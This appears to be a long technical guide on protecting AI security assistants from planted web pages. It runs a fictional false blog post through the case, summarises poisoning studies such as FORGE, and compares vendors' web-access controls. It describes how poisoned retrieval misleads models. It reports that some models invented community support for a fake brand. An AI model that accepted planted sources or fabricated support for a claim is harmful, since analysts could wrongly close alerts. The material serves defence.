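Excluding flagged domains would thus remove only about one domain in 286. But the remaining 99.65% may still publish false claims, because security vendors look for malware, stolen logins and contact with attackers' servers. The ExampleSec post is plain text with none of these, so a scanner would be correct to rate its site clean even though the post's main claim is false.

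Scores are also late and incomplete for the threats they do cover. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that blocklists took a median of 16.3 days to list domains that phishers had registered, and 86 days to list hacked ones. The FBI has published a large list of domains connected to FUNNULL, a company that supplied infrastructure for scam sites. According to CircleID's *Cybercriminals Are Driving Significant Domain Name Market Demand*, only 57% of those domains ever appeared on the blocklists monitored for the article.

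### A rule for combining the signals

The software should exclude a page before the model reads it if at least two vendors flag its domain for malware or phishing, or if the domain name imitates a listed publisher's. A single flag is often a mistake, so it should only lower the page's weight. The software should log excluded pages, because a site with a bad reputation that vouches for a suspicious domain is worth investigating.

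A young domain, a missing creation date, or a registrar with an unusually bad record should also lower a page's weight without excluding it. Interisle found that at some registrars, more than half of the new domains in 2025 were on blocklists. A hidden owner's name should make no difference. An old registration or a clean score should not raise a page's weight, since an attacker can get both.

A person should look at a page that could change the verdict on an alert if any of the following is true:

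- The domain's first certificate or DNS traffic is older than its creation date.
- The site has recently changed its owner or its subject.
- The site and the domain it vouches for have the same registrar and registration date.
- No listed publisher or trusted intelligence supports the page's claim.

The third condition would catch a careless attacker. Mashood and Nabeel found that 78% of attackers' domains belonged to groups of five or more registered through the same registrar on the same day. Unrelated domains rarely match this way. Even two domains registered through the same registrar in the same year have only about a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a registration date. The match can be innocent when a software developer vouches for its own update server, but ExampleSec claims to be an independent security company.

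The verdict stays "uncertain" until someone has checked the page. The fourth condition matters most because it doesn't depend on the domain's history. If the attacker had published the ExampleSec post on a ten-year-old domain with a clean record, the post could pass every other check, but it would still be the only source calling `updates-winsecure[.]com` harmless.

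## Ranking and labelling open-web results in answers

Without further limits, the model reads a page that passes the age and reputation checks alongside everything else it retrieves. A team that wants to keep unlisted pages can have the assistant read trusted sources first, rank web pages by who controls them, and show open-web findings separately. Ranking helps only modestly in the published tests, so the team also needs a rule about which decisions can rest on open-web evidence.

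### Reading trusted sources first

Microsoft's *Safe web search in Dragon Copilot* describes how Dragon Copilot, its assistant for clinicians, first checks the trusted clinical sources that the user has selected. If these can't answer the question, the assistant asks whether to search the web, and does so only if the user selects "Allow web response". It then labels the answer as coming from the web and links to the pages. Microsoft's *Use Copilot chat in Dragon Copilot experience for nurses* describes the same sequence, with administrators controlling which sources are available.

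Microsoft wanted to avoid "no response" results and keep clinicians from browsing unreliable sites, according to its announcement, *Dragon Copilot centralizes trusted medical content and relevant contextual information in-workflow* (hadasb, Hoorne and Kveler, 2026). Security teams have the same problem, because an analyst whose assistant keeps finding nothing will probably open an ordinary search engine, where none of the team's limits on sources apply.

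Dragon Copilot's safeguards would do little against a planted page. It accepts only encrypted sites with valid certificates, but anyone can get a certificate for a site they control. It also uses Bing's filters for harmful and non-clinical content. Microsoft says the system "verifies evidence" for every web source but doesn't explain how. Its way of limiting queries is more useful to security teams. The product sends only a short keyword query, never the patient's record. A security assistant can likewise search for a domain name without sending the whole alert, which may contain usernames and the names of internal machines.

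In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. They put 287 questions to Google's Gemini models twice, once with about 670 vetted articles and once with web search. Experts flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the vetted articles far less often, and only for being out of date. But the articles were from 2011 to 2013 and often didn't cover the question, in which case the model declined to answer.

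Most flags came from a single reviewer, so 35% is a rough figure. The study also found that fluent, relevant web answers were no less likely than other web answers to have a flagged source, so an analyst can't judge an answer's sources by its fluency or relevance.

Asking the model to prefer trusted sites is a weak substitute for searching them first. When Einarsson and colleagues put a list of trusted domains in the prompt, the share of citations that went to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%. The team's software should therefore search only the allowlisted domains first, and run a second search without the allowlist only if the first fails to answer the question. The software shouldn't rely entirely on the model to decide whether the first search answered the question, because the model might accept a page about a similarly named domain. If the question is about a domain or a CVE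 number, the software can check whether any trusted result contains that exact string.

Searching trusted sources first protects answers to questions those sources cover, such as which release fixes a flaw, because the assistant never reads the planted page. It doesn't help with questions about `updates-winsecure[.]com`, because no trusted source mentions that domain. The assistant then searches the open web and finds the ExampleSec post.

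### The FORGE experiment

In March 2026, China Central Television exposed companies that planted fake reviews online and could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of Chinese AI assistants within hours. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) introduces FORGE, a test of how readily models accept such pages.

Researchers wrote a shopping query for each of 225 real products in 15 categories, ran a live web search for each query, and saved the first ten suitable pages. In the top three pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one, keeping the addresses, order and writing style the same. They then gave the ten pages to 12 models and counted how many answers contained the invented brand.

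The share averaged 42.7%, ranging from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral-3R. Almost all the affected answers (99%) recommended the invented brand in their numbered list, and 57% put it first. When the researchers left the pages unaltered, none of 275 answers contained an invented brand.

Models did better on subjects where they had more prior knowledge. The invented brand appeared in 23% of answers about phones and computers and in 82% of answers about restaurants. Across the 15 categories, models recommended the invented brand less often where they agreed more on real brands without search results (a correlation of −0.65). Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, so a larger model was not always safer.

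The order of the pages had a large effect. The researchers tested six open-weights models, which anyone can download, on questions about digital products, altering one page at a time. An altered page at rank 1 put the fake into as many as 27% of a model's answers, compared with 1% to 4% at ranks 2 to 10. In 52% of the searches the researchers saved, the page at rank 1 was one that ordinary users could write on.

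The fake also appeared more often when no genuine material remained on the page. In a smaller comparison, it appeared in 25% of answers when the researchers added a promotional paragraph and left the real brands in place, 38% when they replaced the real brand, and 78% when they wrote the whole page themselves.

In the one direct test of whether reasoning before answering helps, Luo and Chen ran two models with reasoning on and off. The fake appeared more often with reasoning on, by 18 percentage points in one model and 9 in the other. Yet when a model noticed and rejected the fake, its reasoning was about six times as long as when it recommended the fake. Longer reasoning may help a model catch the fake, or a model may simply write more once it has found a problem.

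In some answers, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also invented support for a fake brand of screen protector. They recommended it as popular in technical communities, although the altered pages contained no such claim. A security assistant would make the same error if it wrote "researchers widely regard this domain as benign" when its only source was one blog post.

### Four defences and their costs

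Luo and Chen tested four defences against the attack on the top three pages.

| Defence | How it works | Effect on the fake brand | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical prompt | Tells the model to distrust unfamiliar brands without support from several independent sources | Appears in 10.5 points more answers across all 12 models | The defence itself does harm |
| Prior filter | Keeps a brand only if the same model also names it without search results | Removes it in 95% of cases | Discards 68% of legitimate recommendations |
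| Agreement filter | Keeps a brand only if at least four of the ten pages name it | Removes it in 90% of cases | Discards 63% of legitimate recommendations |
| Re-ranking | Puts editorial pages first, shops next and user-written pages last | Falls from 50.4% to 42.1% of answers on six models | Discards nothing, but leads some answers to recommend the fake for the first time |

The sceptical prompt did the most harm with the six commercial models, raising the share of answers in which the fake appeared by an average of 24 percentage points. With the six open-weights models, the share fell by 3 points. Luo and Chen think the prompt draws a model's attention to a name it would otherwise have ignored. Another possible reason is that the fake was on three pages, so it seemed to have the independent support the prompt required.

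The agreement filter's 90% figure depends on the threshold. The fake was on exactly three pages, so the filter removed it with a threshold of four but caught it only 2% of the time with a threshold of three. An attacker who planted a fourth page would have got past the filter at either setting.

Both filters would be too strict for a security team. The prior filter would discard true reports about a new domain along with false ones. The agreement filter would discard the first report of a new attack, and finding those reports is one of the main reasons to search the open web. It would be better to keep such a report and mark it "one source only".

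Re-ranking removed the fake from 219 answers but introduced it into 106 others. The researchers had altered the top three pages regardless of who controlled them, so re-ranking sometimes moved an altered editorial page to the top. Real attackers usually find it much harder to change a newspaper's page than to post on a forum, so the test may understate how well re-ranking works against forum posts.

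It may also overstate how well re-ranking works against an attacker with a website. Luo and Chen classified 63 domains by hand and treated every other site as commercial. Under that rule, ExampleSec's blog would rank above every forum. A security team should rank unknown publishers last, and can rank pages on new domains lower still.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a gentler method on health questions. They multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a weight for its type of source:

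score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × λ(*s*)

The weight λ was 0.90 for government documents, 0.50 for blogs and 0.35 for unknown sources. These weights reduced the share of planted documents in the top five results only from 32% to 28%, and for two of the ten questions the share rose. The test used just 120 documents, and the researchers note that an attacker could bypass the weights by giving a document a false source label.

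Weights make little difference when the planted page is the only one that answers the analyst's question. Suppose the ExampleSec post has a similarity of 0.9 to the question, and a CISA page about a different domain has 0.2. The post scores 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.32 and the CISA page scores 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18, so the post still comes first. Ranking every government page above every blog would put the post last, but it would still be the only page with an answer.

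### What shopping questions can show about security

FORGE is good evidence that models give too much weight to the first page they read and that they are easier to mislead on unfamiliar subjects. An English version of the test, with ten products in each of three categories, ranked the subjects in the same order of difficulty. Both findings probably apply to security, where a new attacker domain is almost completely unfamiliar to a model.

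The percentages are much less likely to carry over. A shopping answer lists several brands, and one fake among them counts as a success for the attacker. An alert gets one verdict, and the model can choose "uncertain". A security assistant may also have the company's own logs, which could contradict a planted page. But FORGE left seven of the ten pages unaltered, while the ExampleSec post may be the only page about its subject. Some of these differences would make an attack harder and others would make it easier, so FORGE doesn't show whether a security team should expect a planted page to succeed 10% or 70% of the time.

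The researchers also placed the altered text in pages that already ranked well, so the test doesn't measure how hard it is to get a page to rank well. They saved the search results in April 2026, and newer models may do better or worse.

### Whether source labels change what a model concludes

Source labels affect models, but repetition can cancel the effect. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weights models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. When the researchers attributed the tables to different invented sources, 11 of the 13 models favoured government offices and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

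The models' preference for the government reversed when the researchers showed the social media account's table twice, even though both copies came from the same account. When the researchers instead put two accounts' names on a single copy, the models still favoured the government. An assistant should therefore merge identical claims into one entry that lists all the publishers, so that an attacker who posts the same text on five sites gets only one entry.

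Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore their original preference. When "Can't be answered" was an option, most models rarely chose it, even though the tables did not contain enough information to settle the question. Teams may therefore not be able to rely on a model to choose "uncertain" on its own. The test used short multiple-choice questions and no reasoning, so an assistant that writes full answers may behave differently.

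All 13 models also gave more weight to a claim with a named source than to one with none. A label that reads "ExampleSec, security vendor" could therefore make the planted post more persuasive. The label should show what the team has established, such as "unknown publisher", rather than the publisher's description of itself.

The style of a text can also counteract its label. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source described a plausible method but reported impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for the number of customers sampled. Adding impossible statistics to the method increased the source's persuasiveness almost three-quarters as much as adding valid ones did.

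The models could find some of these errors. They identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time when Pradhan and Goley showed them the claim about customers by itself and asked for a statistical review. In the discussion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious but still gave the source significant weight. Even listing the exact checks in the prompt didn't make the models doubt only the impossible statistics, because every model that came to trust those less also trusted valid ones less.

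The ExampleSec post has the same style, with network captures, certificates and a detection count. A team could use a separate model call to check each important open-web claim in isolation before the assistant answers. These checks would cost extra, and they would produce false alarms because the models in the study criticised every claim they reviewed alone, including the valid ones.

### Whether labels change what readers believe

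Recent studies of readers mostly test labels showing whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), readers gave comments labelled as human-written an average trust score of 3.69, compared with 2.88 for comments labelled as AI-written and 2.71 for comments with no label. Readers were slightly less confident about comments with faulty reasoning, but the drop was statistically significant only when there was no label. Labels might therefore distract people from the argument, but the evidence is weak because the size of the drop did not differ significantly between labelled and unlabelled comments.

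A label doesn't remove the appeal of a well-written text. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), the label and the actual author each affected trust. Among texts labelled as AI-written, those written by a language model scored 3.78 and those written by people scored 3.56. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects* (2025) found that labelling had a modest effect in an experiment on a representative sample of British adults.

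None of these studies tested a label such as "open web, unvetted" on security analysts, and apparently no other published study has. An analyst who sees the label on fifty answers a day may stop noticing it. Labels are easy to add and worth having, but a team shouldn't count on them to keep analysts from accepting a false answer.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence analysts have used two-part labels since the Second World War, when British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code. The code grades a source's reliability from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that nobody can judge yet. It grades the information's credibility from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth nobody can judge. A report from a completely reliable source might be graded A5 if it contradicts everything else known.

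Grading the source and each claim separately suits planted pages because they often mix true and false claims. ExampleSec gets an F because it has no track record. Its claim that VirusTotal shows 0 detections gets a 1 if the analyst checks VirusTotal and finds the same number, while its claim that the domain is a harmless update server gets a 6. With a single score for the whole page, the accurate detection count would make the claim about the update server seem more credible.

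People find it hard to judge the two grades separately. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to rate information with different pairs of grades. The analysts rated A5 information as more trustworthy than E1 information, but less likely to be accurate. The word "trustworthy" apparently made them think of the source, even though the question was about the information. Answers meant to help analysts judge a claim should therefore use words such as "accurate" or "confirmed".

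Security tools already support this kind of grading. SANS, a security training organisation, has adapted the code to threat intelligence. It notes that MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat intelligence, includes the grades as tags. OpenCTI's *Reliability and Confidence* treats a source's reliability as a separate measure, which organisations often set centrally. For a publisher on the allowlist, the letter can vary by the kinds of claim in the team's list, so Cisco might get an A for affected versions and a C for severity.

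CISA uses the credibility half of the code to score domains and other technical traces that organisations share with it. Its *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) rates a claim that a domain is malicious as "Confirmed" if the organisation's own sensors have detected it and "Probably True" if an analyst has verified it. A claim supported by another outside source is "Possibly True", or 50 out of 100, and one with no support is "Doubtfully True", or 30. The sender's reputation doesn't affect the score.

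The framework also covers claims that a domain is benign. ExampleSec's claim would score 30 if the domain were not on a list of known harmless sites and no other source supported it. If the attacker planted a second post and the team counted it as another source, the score would rise to 50, which CISA treats as neutral.

CISA rates a "benign" claim as "Improbable" if the organisation has observed the domain, on the grounds that people don't normally write detection rules for harmless things. That makes sense when a security sensor detected the domain, but not when the domain only appears in ordinary traffic logs, because office laptops contact thousands of harmless domains.

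### An answer layout for the running example

The table shows how the assistant could answer the question about `updates-winsecure[.]com`. The dates are invented.

| Part of the answer | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Verdict | Uncertain. The alert stays open. |
| Trusted findings | Company logs show 12 laptops contacting the domain since 1 December. The licensed feed and the listed publishers have nothing on it. All searches ran successfully on 3 December. |
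| Open-web findings | One page, from ExampleSec, an unknown publisher. The page is dated 24 November, and the assistant first found it on 3 December. It claims that the domain is a browser extension's update server. Source F, claim 6. |
| Conflicts | ExampleSec acknowledges that several platforms have flagged the domain, but cites 0 detections on VirusTotal. No trusted source supports its claim that the flags are false alarms. |
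| Unknown | Which program on the laptops makes the connections, what it sends, and which extension ExampleSec means. |
| Next step | Identify the program on one laptop. If it is an extension, ask the developer about the domain. |

The assistant should write the trusted findings before it reads any open-web page, and the team's software should then lock them. Otherwise, a planted page could change how the model summarises the company's own logs. This takes at least one more model call per question. If the product logs the assistant's steps, an analyst can check that they happened in the right order.

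The software, not the model, should fill in the publisher, dates, grades and number of sources. In the Texas test, a publisher count would have shown "one" beside the three statements the model took from the ExampleSec post. The answer needs two dates because an attacker can put any date on a page.

The "unknown" label keeps readers from mistaking a lack of evidence for a sign of safety. ThreatConnect's guide to its threat scores, *CAL Global Threat Score*, warns that a low score doesn't mean something is safe.

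Conflicts between sources need a separate part of the answer because a model that has to write one smooth paragraph may leave out the weaker side, and the open-web page is sometimes right. If a researcher reports that attackers can bypass a vendor's patch, but the vendor's page still lists the flaw as fixed, the analyst needs to see both claims with their dates.

### What open-web evidence may decide

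Open-web evidence alone may prompt an enquiry, but it must not close an alert or trigger an action such as blocking a domain, disconnecting a laptop, changing a setting or writing an exception. This rule applies whether the evidence suggests that something is safe or malicious, so it also covers a planted page falsely labelling a supplier's genuine update server as malicious.

The software that rejects a "benign" verdict after an empty search can enforce this rule too. It should accept "benign" or "malicious" only when the answer includes at least one trusted finding that supports that verdict. A log entry showing that laptops contacted the domain wouldn't count, because it fits either verdict. Nor would more open-web pages, however many repeat the claim.

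The main drawback is the extra time analysts spend. If a team handles 300 alerts a day and 5% of them depend entirely on open-web evidence, 15 more alerts stay open each day. At ten minutes each, they add two and a half hours of work. These numbers are assumptions, and a team can work out its own from past tickets.

A person can still act on an open-web report in an emergency. If several researchers report that attackers are using a new flaw and the vendor hasn't responded, the shift leader may reasonably disconnect the affected server. The ticket should record who decided and that the evidence was unvetted, so somebody rechecks the evidence when the vendor publishes.

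The rule fails if open-web claims can turn into trusted ones. Suppose an analyst pastes "benign, browser extension update server" from the ExampleSec post into a ticket. Six months later, another analyst asks about the domain, and the assistant finds the ticket in the company's records, which count as trusted intelligence. The label and grades have to stay with the claim wherever the team stores it, and the assistant should treat a ticket that relies only on open-web evidence as open-web evidence.

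## Checking what vendors say their security assistants do

A team that writes its own assistant can build in all of these limits, but a team that buys a finished product gets only the settings the vendor provides. To learn whether the ExampleSec post could reach such a product, the team has to start from what the vendor has published, some of which is vague or out of date.

### Questions to ask a vendor

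1. Can the assistant search the open web, and can it open a web address that somebody gives it? A vendor may answer no to the first question while the product still does the second.
2. Is web access on by default, and who can turn it off?
3. Which search engine does it use? The team needs to know this to check whether the engine has indexed a test page.
4. Can the team allow or block individual domains?
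5. Do answers mark what came from the web, and can an analyst see pages that the model read without citing?
6. Can a custom agent, an uploaded file or a connection to an outside service bring in web text after the team has turned web search off?

It helps to sort the answers by the evidence behind them. An answer is "documented" if it appears in the technical instructions that administrators follow. Those instructions are fairly reliable, because customers notice when a setting doesn't work as described. An answer is "claimed in marketing" if it appears only on a data sheet, a product page or a launch post. Such a claim often covers a whole product in one sentence, and the product may have gained parts since the claim was written. An answer is "not stated" if the vendor's public material on the feature doesn't answer the question. The control may still exist, so the team has to ask the vendor.

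Each answer also needs a date, because vendors change these products every few months.

### Microsoft Security Copilot

Security Copilot can read the open web through plugins, which are add-ons that each connect it to a service or a set of data. Microsoft lists one called "Public web" among those it preinstalls. According to Microsoft's training page *Describe Security Copilot plugins*, website plugins need no login or setup. Copilot uses any active plugin automatically, so an analyst who asks about `updates-winsecure[.]com` may get web material without asking for a search.

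Preinstalled plugins are available by default to both owners, who administer the product, and contributors, who use it. Microsoft's plugin pages don't make clear whether the Public web switch is on by default, and they don't name the search engine, which is presumably Bing.

Microsoft lets owners set each preinstalled plugin to "All users" or "Owners only". A change takes effect immediately and also applies in products with Security Copilot built in, such as Microsoft Defender. Setting the web plugin to "Owners only" removes contributors' web access, but each owner still has to switch the plugin off personally, which an owner who also investigates alerts can easily forget.

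Security Copilot's documented choice is between searching the whole web and none of it. There appears to be no documented way to allow some domains and block others. The plugin pages describe no such setting, and Microsoft's release notes through April 2026 announce none. Microsoft does let customers of Copilot Studio, its tool for building general-purpose agents, limit web search to specific addresses.

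With the plugin off, the assistant can still use the separate Microsoft Threat Intelligence plugin to look up a domain's reputation, registration data, certificates and DNS records in Microsoft's own collections. For `updates-winsecure[.]com`, that would probably show a recent registration and little else, which supports a verdict of "uncertain".

#### Agents and promptbooks

Restricting the Public web plugin may not restrict Security Copilot's agents, which carry out longer tasks such as sorting reported phishing emails. When someone sets up an agent, Copilot enables the plugins it requires, for that agent alone. An agent that requires Public web could therefore presumably search the web in an organisation even if contributors there cannot.

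Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether its security agents support plugins. In a Q&A about a public preview of six agents, including one that writes a regular threat briefing, Microsoft states that agents "don't support plugins". However, *Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent (standalone experience)* now lists the Microsoft Threat Intelligence plugin as a requirement, so the older answer is probably out of date. The briefing agent does not require Public web. A team can check the requirements of every agent before installing it, including agents from other companies. About 30 partner-built agents became available in September 2025, when Microsoft also began letting customers build their own.

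Web text can also get in through a promptbook, a saved series of prompts that runs in order. Microsoft supplies one called "Check impact of an external threat article". The analyst enters the address of any article, and Copilot extracts domains, file hashes and other traces of the threat from it, then writes queries to search the company's logs for them. Microsoft lists only one required plugin, Microsoft Threat Intelligence, so the promptbook may well work with Public web turned off.

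An analyst who found the ExampleSec post and ran this promptbook on it would give the planted text directly to the assistant. A planted page that accuses an innocent supplier could do more damage here, because the promptbook is designed to collect signs of attack. The promptbook might list the supplier's genuine update server as a sign of attack and write a query that finds it on every laptop.

#### Records of what Copilot read

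In ordinary sessions, Security Copilot shows its intermediate steps in a process log, which Microsoft recommends using to check an answer's sources. In the preview, the record for agents gave each step's title, status, duration and time, but no detailed account of what the agent did. An analyst might be able to tell that an agent had searched the web, but not what it found.

#### Adding an allowlist to Security Copilot

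A team that wants an allowlist in Security Copilot could turn off Public web and write a custom plugin that calls the team's own search server, which would apply the list. Microsoft doesn't describe this use, but custom plugins are meant for reaching outside services. By default, only owners can add custom plugins. Keeping that default is best, because a contributor who could add plugins could add one that searches the entire web.

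### CrowdStrike Charlotte AI

CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells an assistant called Charlotte AI for Falcon, its platform for monitoring computers, user accounts and cloud systems. CrowdStrike's public statements about Charlotte AI's sources have changed each year.

In 2024, CrowdStrike's data sheet *Charlotte AI* stated that the assistant "only uses the high-fidelity data from the Falcon platform". CrowdStrike presented this as a safeguard against data poisoning and invented answers. If the statement was accurate, Charlotte AI could not have found the ExampleSec post through a web search.

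The 2025 edition of CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* makes a looser claim. It says every response draws on validated Falcon data "or user-defined data, not generic or public sources", and it no longer mentions data poisoning. CrowdStrike doesn't define "user-defined data", but the term would seem to include an article that an analyst saved from a website and uploaded.

By September 2026, neither sentence was on the product page. CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* instead advertises custom agents, which customers build in a workspace called AgentWorks and supply with knowledge files. Customers can also connect "any tool or third-party agent" through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to outside software. Web search is one of the tools people connect through MCP.

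CrowdStrike may still apply the restriction even though the sentence is gone, since companies rewrite product pages for many reasons. But the 2025 promise covered "every response", which is hard to reconcile with a custom agent that has a web search tool, unless CrowdStrike counts whatever the tool returns as user-defined data. In that case, the promise would exclude almost no sources.

What a buyer can assume now depends on the part of the product:

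- **Chat.** The 2025 data sheet appears to be the latest explicit public statement. A buyer should ask CrowdStrike to confirm that it still applies.
- **Ready-made agents.** CrowdStrike's *Unleash mission-ready agents* lists a Threat Intelligence Agent and "Recon Agents" that look for "external risk", without naming their sources. The Recon Agents are the ones to ask about first, because Falcon's records of a customer's own machines would reveal little about risks outside the company.
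- **Custom agents.** The customer chooses the sources. According to CrowdStrike's *Build your AI security workforce*, a page from autumn 2026, customers define what data each agent can access, and an audit log records every run. It is unclear whether a customer can permit a search tool for some domains only or has to permit the whole tool.

CrowdStrike says that its ready-made agents produce only information, summaries and recommendations by default. Actions that affect the customer's systems need explicit configuration and approval. A poisoned answer therefore can't block a server by itself, but an analyst may still accept a recommendation to close an alert.

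All of these statements come from data sheets and product pages. A buyer should ask for the technical documentation before relying on any of them.

### Google Threat Intelligence

Google Threat Intelligence is a subscription service with a conversational assistant called Agentic. Google publishes more detail than the other two vendors about where its assistant's answers come from.

Google's *Agentic User Guide* says the assistant gives priority to Google's curated intelligence. It also uses "previously filtered OSINT" (open-source intelligence, which is collected from public sources) and, "in certain cases", results from Google Search. Google doesn't explain the filter or define the cases. The most natural case is a question that the curated intelligence doesn't cover, such as one about `updates-winsecure[.]com`. The assistant may therefore be most likely to search the web when it has little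 or no trusted information to compare with a planted page.

Analysts can see when the assistant uses web sources. Google's *Agentic Platform* describes a box for each tool the assistant uses, including Google Search, showing the raw data the tool returned. A side panel lists the sources in two groups, "GTI" for Google's database and "Web" for everything else. The raw data matters more than the panel because it also covers pages the answer doesn't cite. The answer combines both groups in one report, so an analyst who doesn't open the panel could miss the distinction.

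Google deletes conversations after 30 days without activity. An analyst who relies on an answer should copy its sources into the ticket the same day.

Users of Google's assistant can put the word "curated" or "osint" in a prompt to choose which data it uses, but Google doesn't describe this as an enforced limit. It may be no stronger than any other instruction to a model. The guide describes no list of permitted or blocked domains, and the only off switch it mentions disables every AI tool for the whole group.

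Google's promotional posts make the web sound more central to the assistant than the user guide does. Google Cloud's *Agentic threat intelligence*, which announced the preview, describes an assistant "scouring everything from the open web and OSINT to the deep and dark web". Google Cloud's *The Agentic Shift* mentions "real-time web search results" alongside reports from Mandiant. The user guide's wording, "in certain cases", is narrower and probably closer to what the product does.

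#### Scheduled and automated questions

On 12 August 2026, Google released previews of two features that run the assistant without an analyst present. *Agentic Flows & API, and Threat Actor Naming Updates* (2026) describes scheduled prompts, such as a daily summary emailed to security leaders, and an interface that lets other software query the agents. In one of Google's examples, an alert about an unknown address triggers an investigation, and the software attaches the results to the alert before anyone looks at it.

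Nobody is watching the search box in these cases, so the team should find out whether the email and the attached notes distinguish "GTI" sources from "Web" sources. If they don't, the team's software should treat the entire output as open-web evidence, which cannot close an alert under the earlier rule.

### Google Security Operations

Google Security Operations, a separate product in which teams store logs and investigate alerts, has a triage agent that investigates an alert and gives a verdict. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent first examines the alert's own details and ends the investigation if it rates the alert as low risk. It consults Google Threat Intelligence only for the remaining alerts. A web page should therefore have no direct influence on the alerts that the agent closes at the first stage. For the rest, the buyer should ask whether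 "Google Threat Intelligence" here means only the curated data or also filtered public reports and Google Search.

The agent's intermediate steps appear in a timeline. Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* says the agent references its sources when it makes a recommendation.

A second agent, still in preview, writes detection rules, which tell the log system when to raise an alert. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* lists the agent's sources, including Mandiant's curated attack patterns, the customer's own telemetry, collections of attack tools and open-source collections of detection rules. Open-source projects often accept contributions from outsiders, so the maintainers' review matters as much as Google's. The agent can test a rule against simulated events. These tests should show whether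 the rule detects the intended attack, but they are less likely to show whether it also raises alerts on harmless programs.

### What the three vendors have stated

The undated entries below come from online documentation, which can change at any time.

| Question | Microsoft Security Copilot | CrowdStrike Charlotte AI | Google Threat Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it search the open web? | Documented: yes, through the Public web plugin | Claimed in marketing: no public sources (2025). The September 2026 page doesn't repeat this | Documented: yes, "in certain cases" |
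| Is web access on by default? | Documented: available to all users. Not stated: whether the switch starts on | Not stated | Documented: the assistant may search on its own |
| Which search engine? | Not stated | Not stated | Documented: Google Search |
| Can a team turn off the web alone? | Documented: yes for contributors; owners switch it off themselves | Not stated | Not stated. Documented: a switch for all AI tools together |
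| Can a team allow or block domains? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Do answers mark web sources? | Documented: a log of steps and sources. Not stated: a separate label for the web | Claimed in marketing: every answer traces back to its data (September 2026) | Documented: a separate "Web" list and the raw search results |
| What else can bring in outside text? | Documented: custom plugins, custom and partner agents, a promptbook that reads any article | Claimed in marketing: custom agents, knowledge files, MCP connections (September 2026) | Documented: uploaded files |

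A team considering other products, such as SentinelOne's Purple AI or Palo Alto Networks' Cortex, can add a column for each. The question in the domains row is the one to press hardest in a sales meeting, because none of the three vendors answers it on its public pages.

### What a closed set of sources leaves exposed

CrowdStrike's 2024 argument for using only its own data is reasonable, because getting a false report past a vendor's analysts is much harder than publishing one on a blog. But false claims can still enter a closed set of sources.

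#### Public reports inside the vendor's data

The filtered OSINT in Google's service comes from public sources. If the ExampleSec post passed the filter and Google stored it, the sources panel might list it under "GTI", which covers everything in Google's database, and the analyst would lose the warning that the "Web" label gives. A buyer should ask whether stored public reports keep the name of their original publisher.

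Vendors also supply data for each other's products. Bitsight, a company that sells data on cyber risk, announced that Microsoft's briefing agent uses Bitsight's data, including material from the dark web, the hidden sites where criminals trade. Microsoft's setup page for the agent doesn't mention Bitsight, so a list of required plugins is not a complete list of sources. Dark-web material isn't vetted in any ordinary sense, and much of it consists of anonymous posts by people with good reason to lie.

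Microsoft lists about three dozen plugins from other companies that customers can add to Security Copilot. One is AbuseIPDB, which collects reports of abusive internet addresses from its users. With that plugin active, an assistant without access to the open web can still repeat recent reports from strangers.

Shared data also makes it easy to count one source twice. If a team subscribes to Bitsight and uses Microsoft's briefing agent, both may report that a domain is malicious based on the same forum post. The rule of merging identical claims therefore has to cover trusted feeds as well as web pages, and it works only if each feed lists the sources of its claims.

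#### The vendor's own mistakes

CrowdStrike reports that Charlotte AI sorts alerts with over 98% accuracy, measured by how often its decisions match those of CrowdStrike's own analysts. At 98%, those analysts would disagree with about six decisions a day for a team that gets 300 alerts a day.

Measuring agreement with the vendor's analysts also can't reveal mistakes that the assistant shares with them. CrowdStrike trains Charlotte AI on its analysts' past decisions. If the analysts had believed a false report about a domain, Charlotte AI might repeat their error, and the benchmark would count it as correct.

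An error in the vendor's intelligence reaches every customer, and a customer with no other source has nothing to check it against. The buyer should ask how the vendor corrects such errors, and whether it tells customers which past answers relied on the faulty intelligence.

#### Text that attackers leave in the customer's data

Logs, emails and scripts are the customer's own data, but attackers write some of their contents, such as the name of a malicious file or the wording of a phishing email. The hacking group UAC-0099 planted its nuclear-weapon prompt this way.

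Microsoft says Security Copilot's safeguards include optional models that detect hidden instructions. These models would probably miss a false comment in a script, such as one describing the script as part of a browser extension.

#### Agents that remember

In Microsoft's preview, the agents store feedback from authorised users and apply it to later cases. In Microsoft's example, an analyst tells the phishing agent that emails from `hrtools.com` come from a training supplier and are not attacks unless a link leads to malware.

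If an analyst gave an agent feedback based on the ExampleSec post, the false claim would persist as it would in a ticket. Microsoft lets administrators decide who may give feedback, and administrators can read, edit and delete what the agent has stored. In the preview, the interface didn't warn users about conflicting feedback, so somebody has to review the stored feedback regularly.

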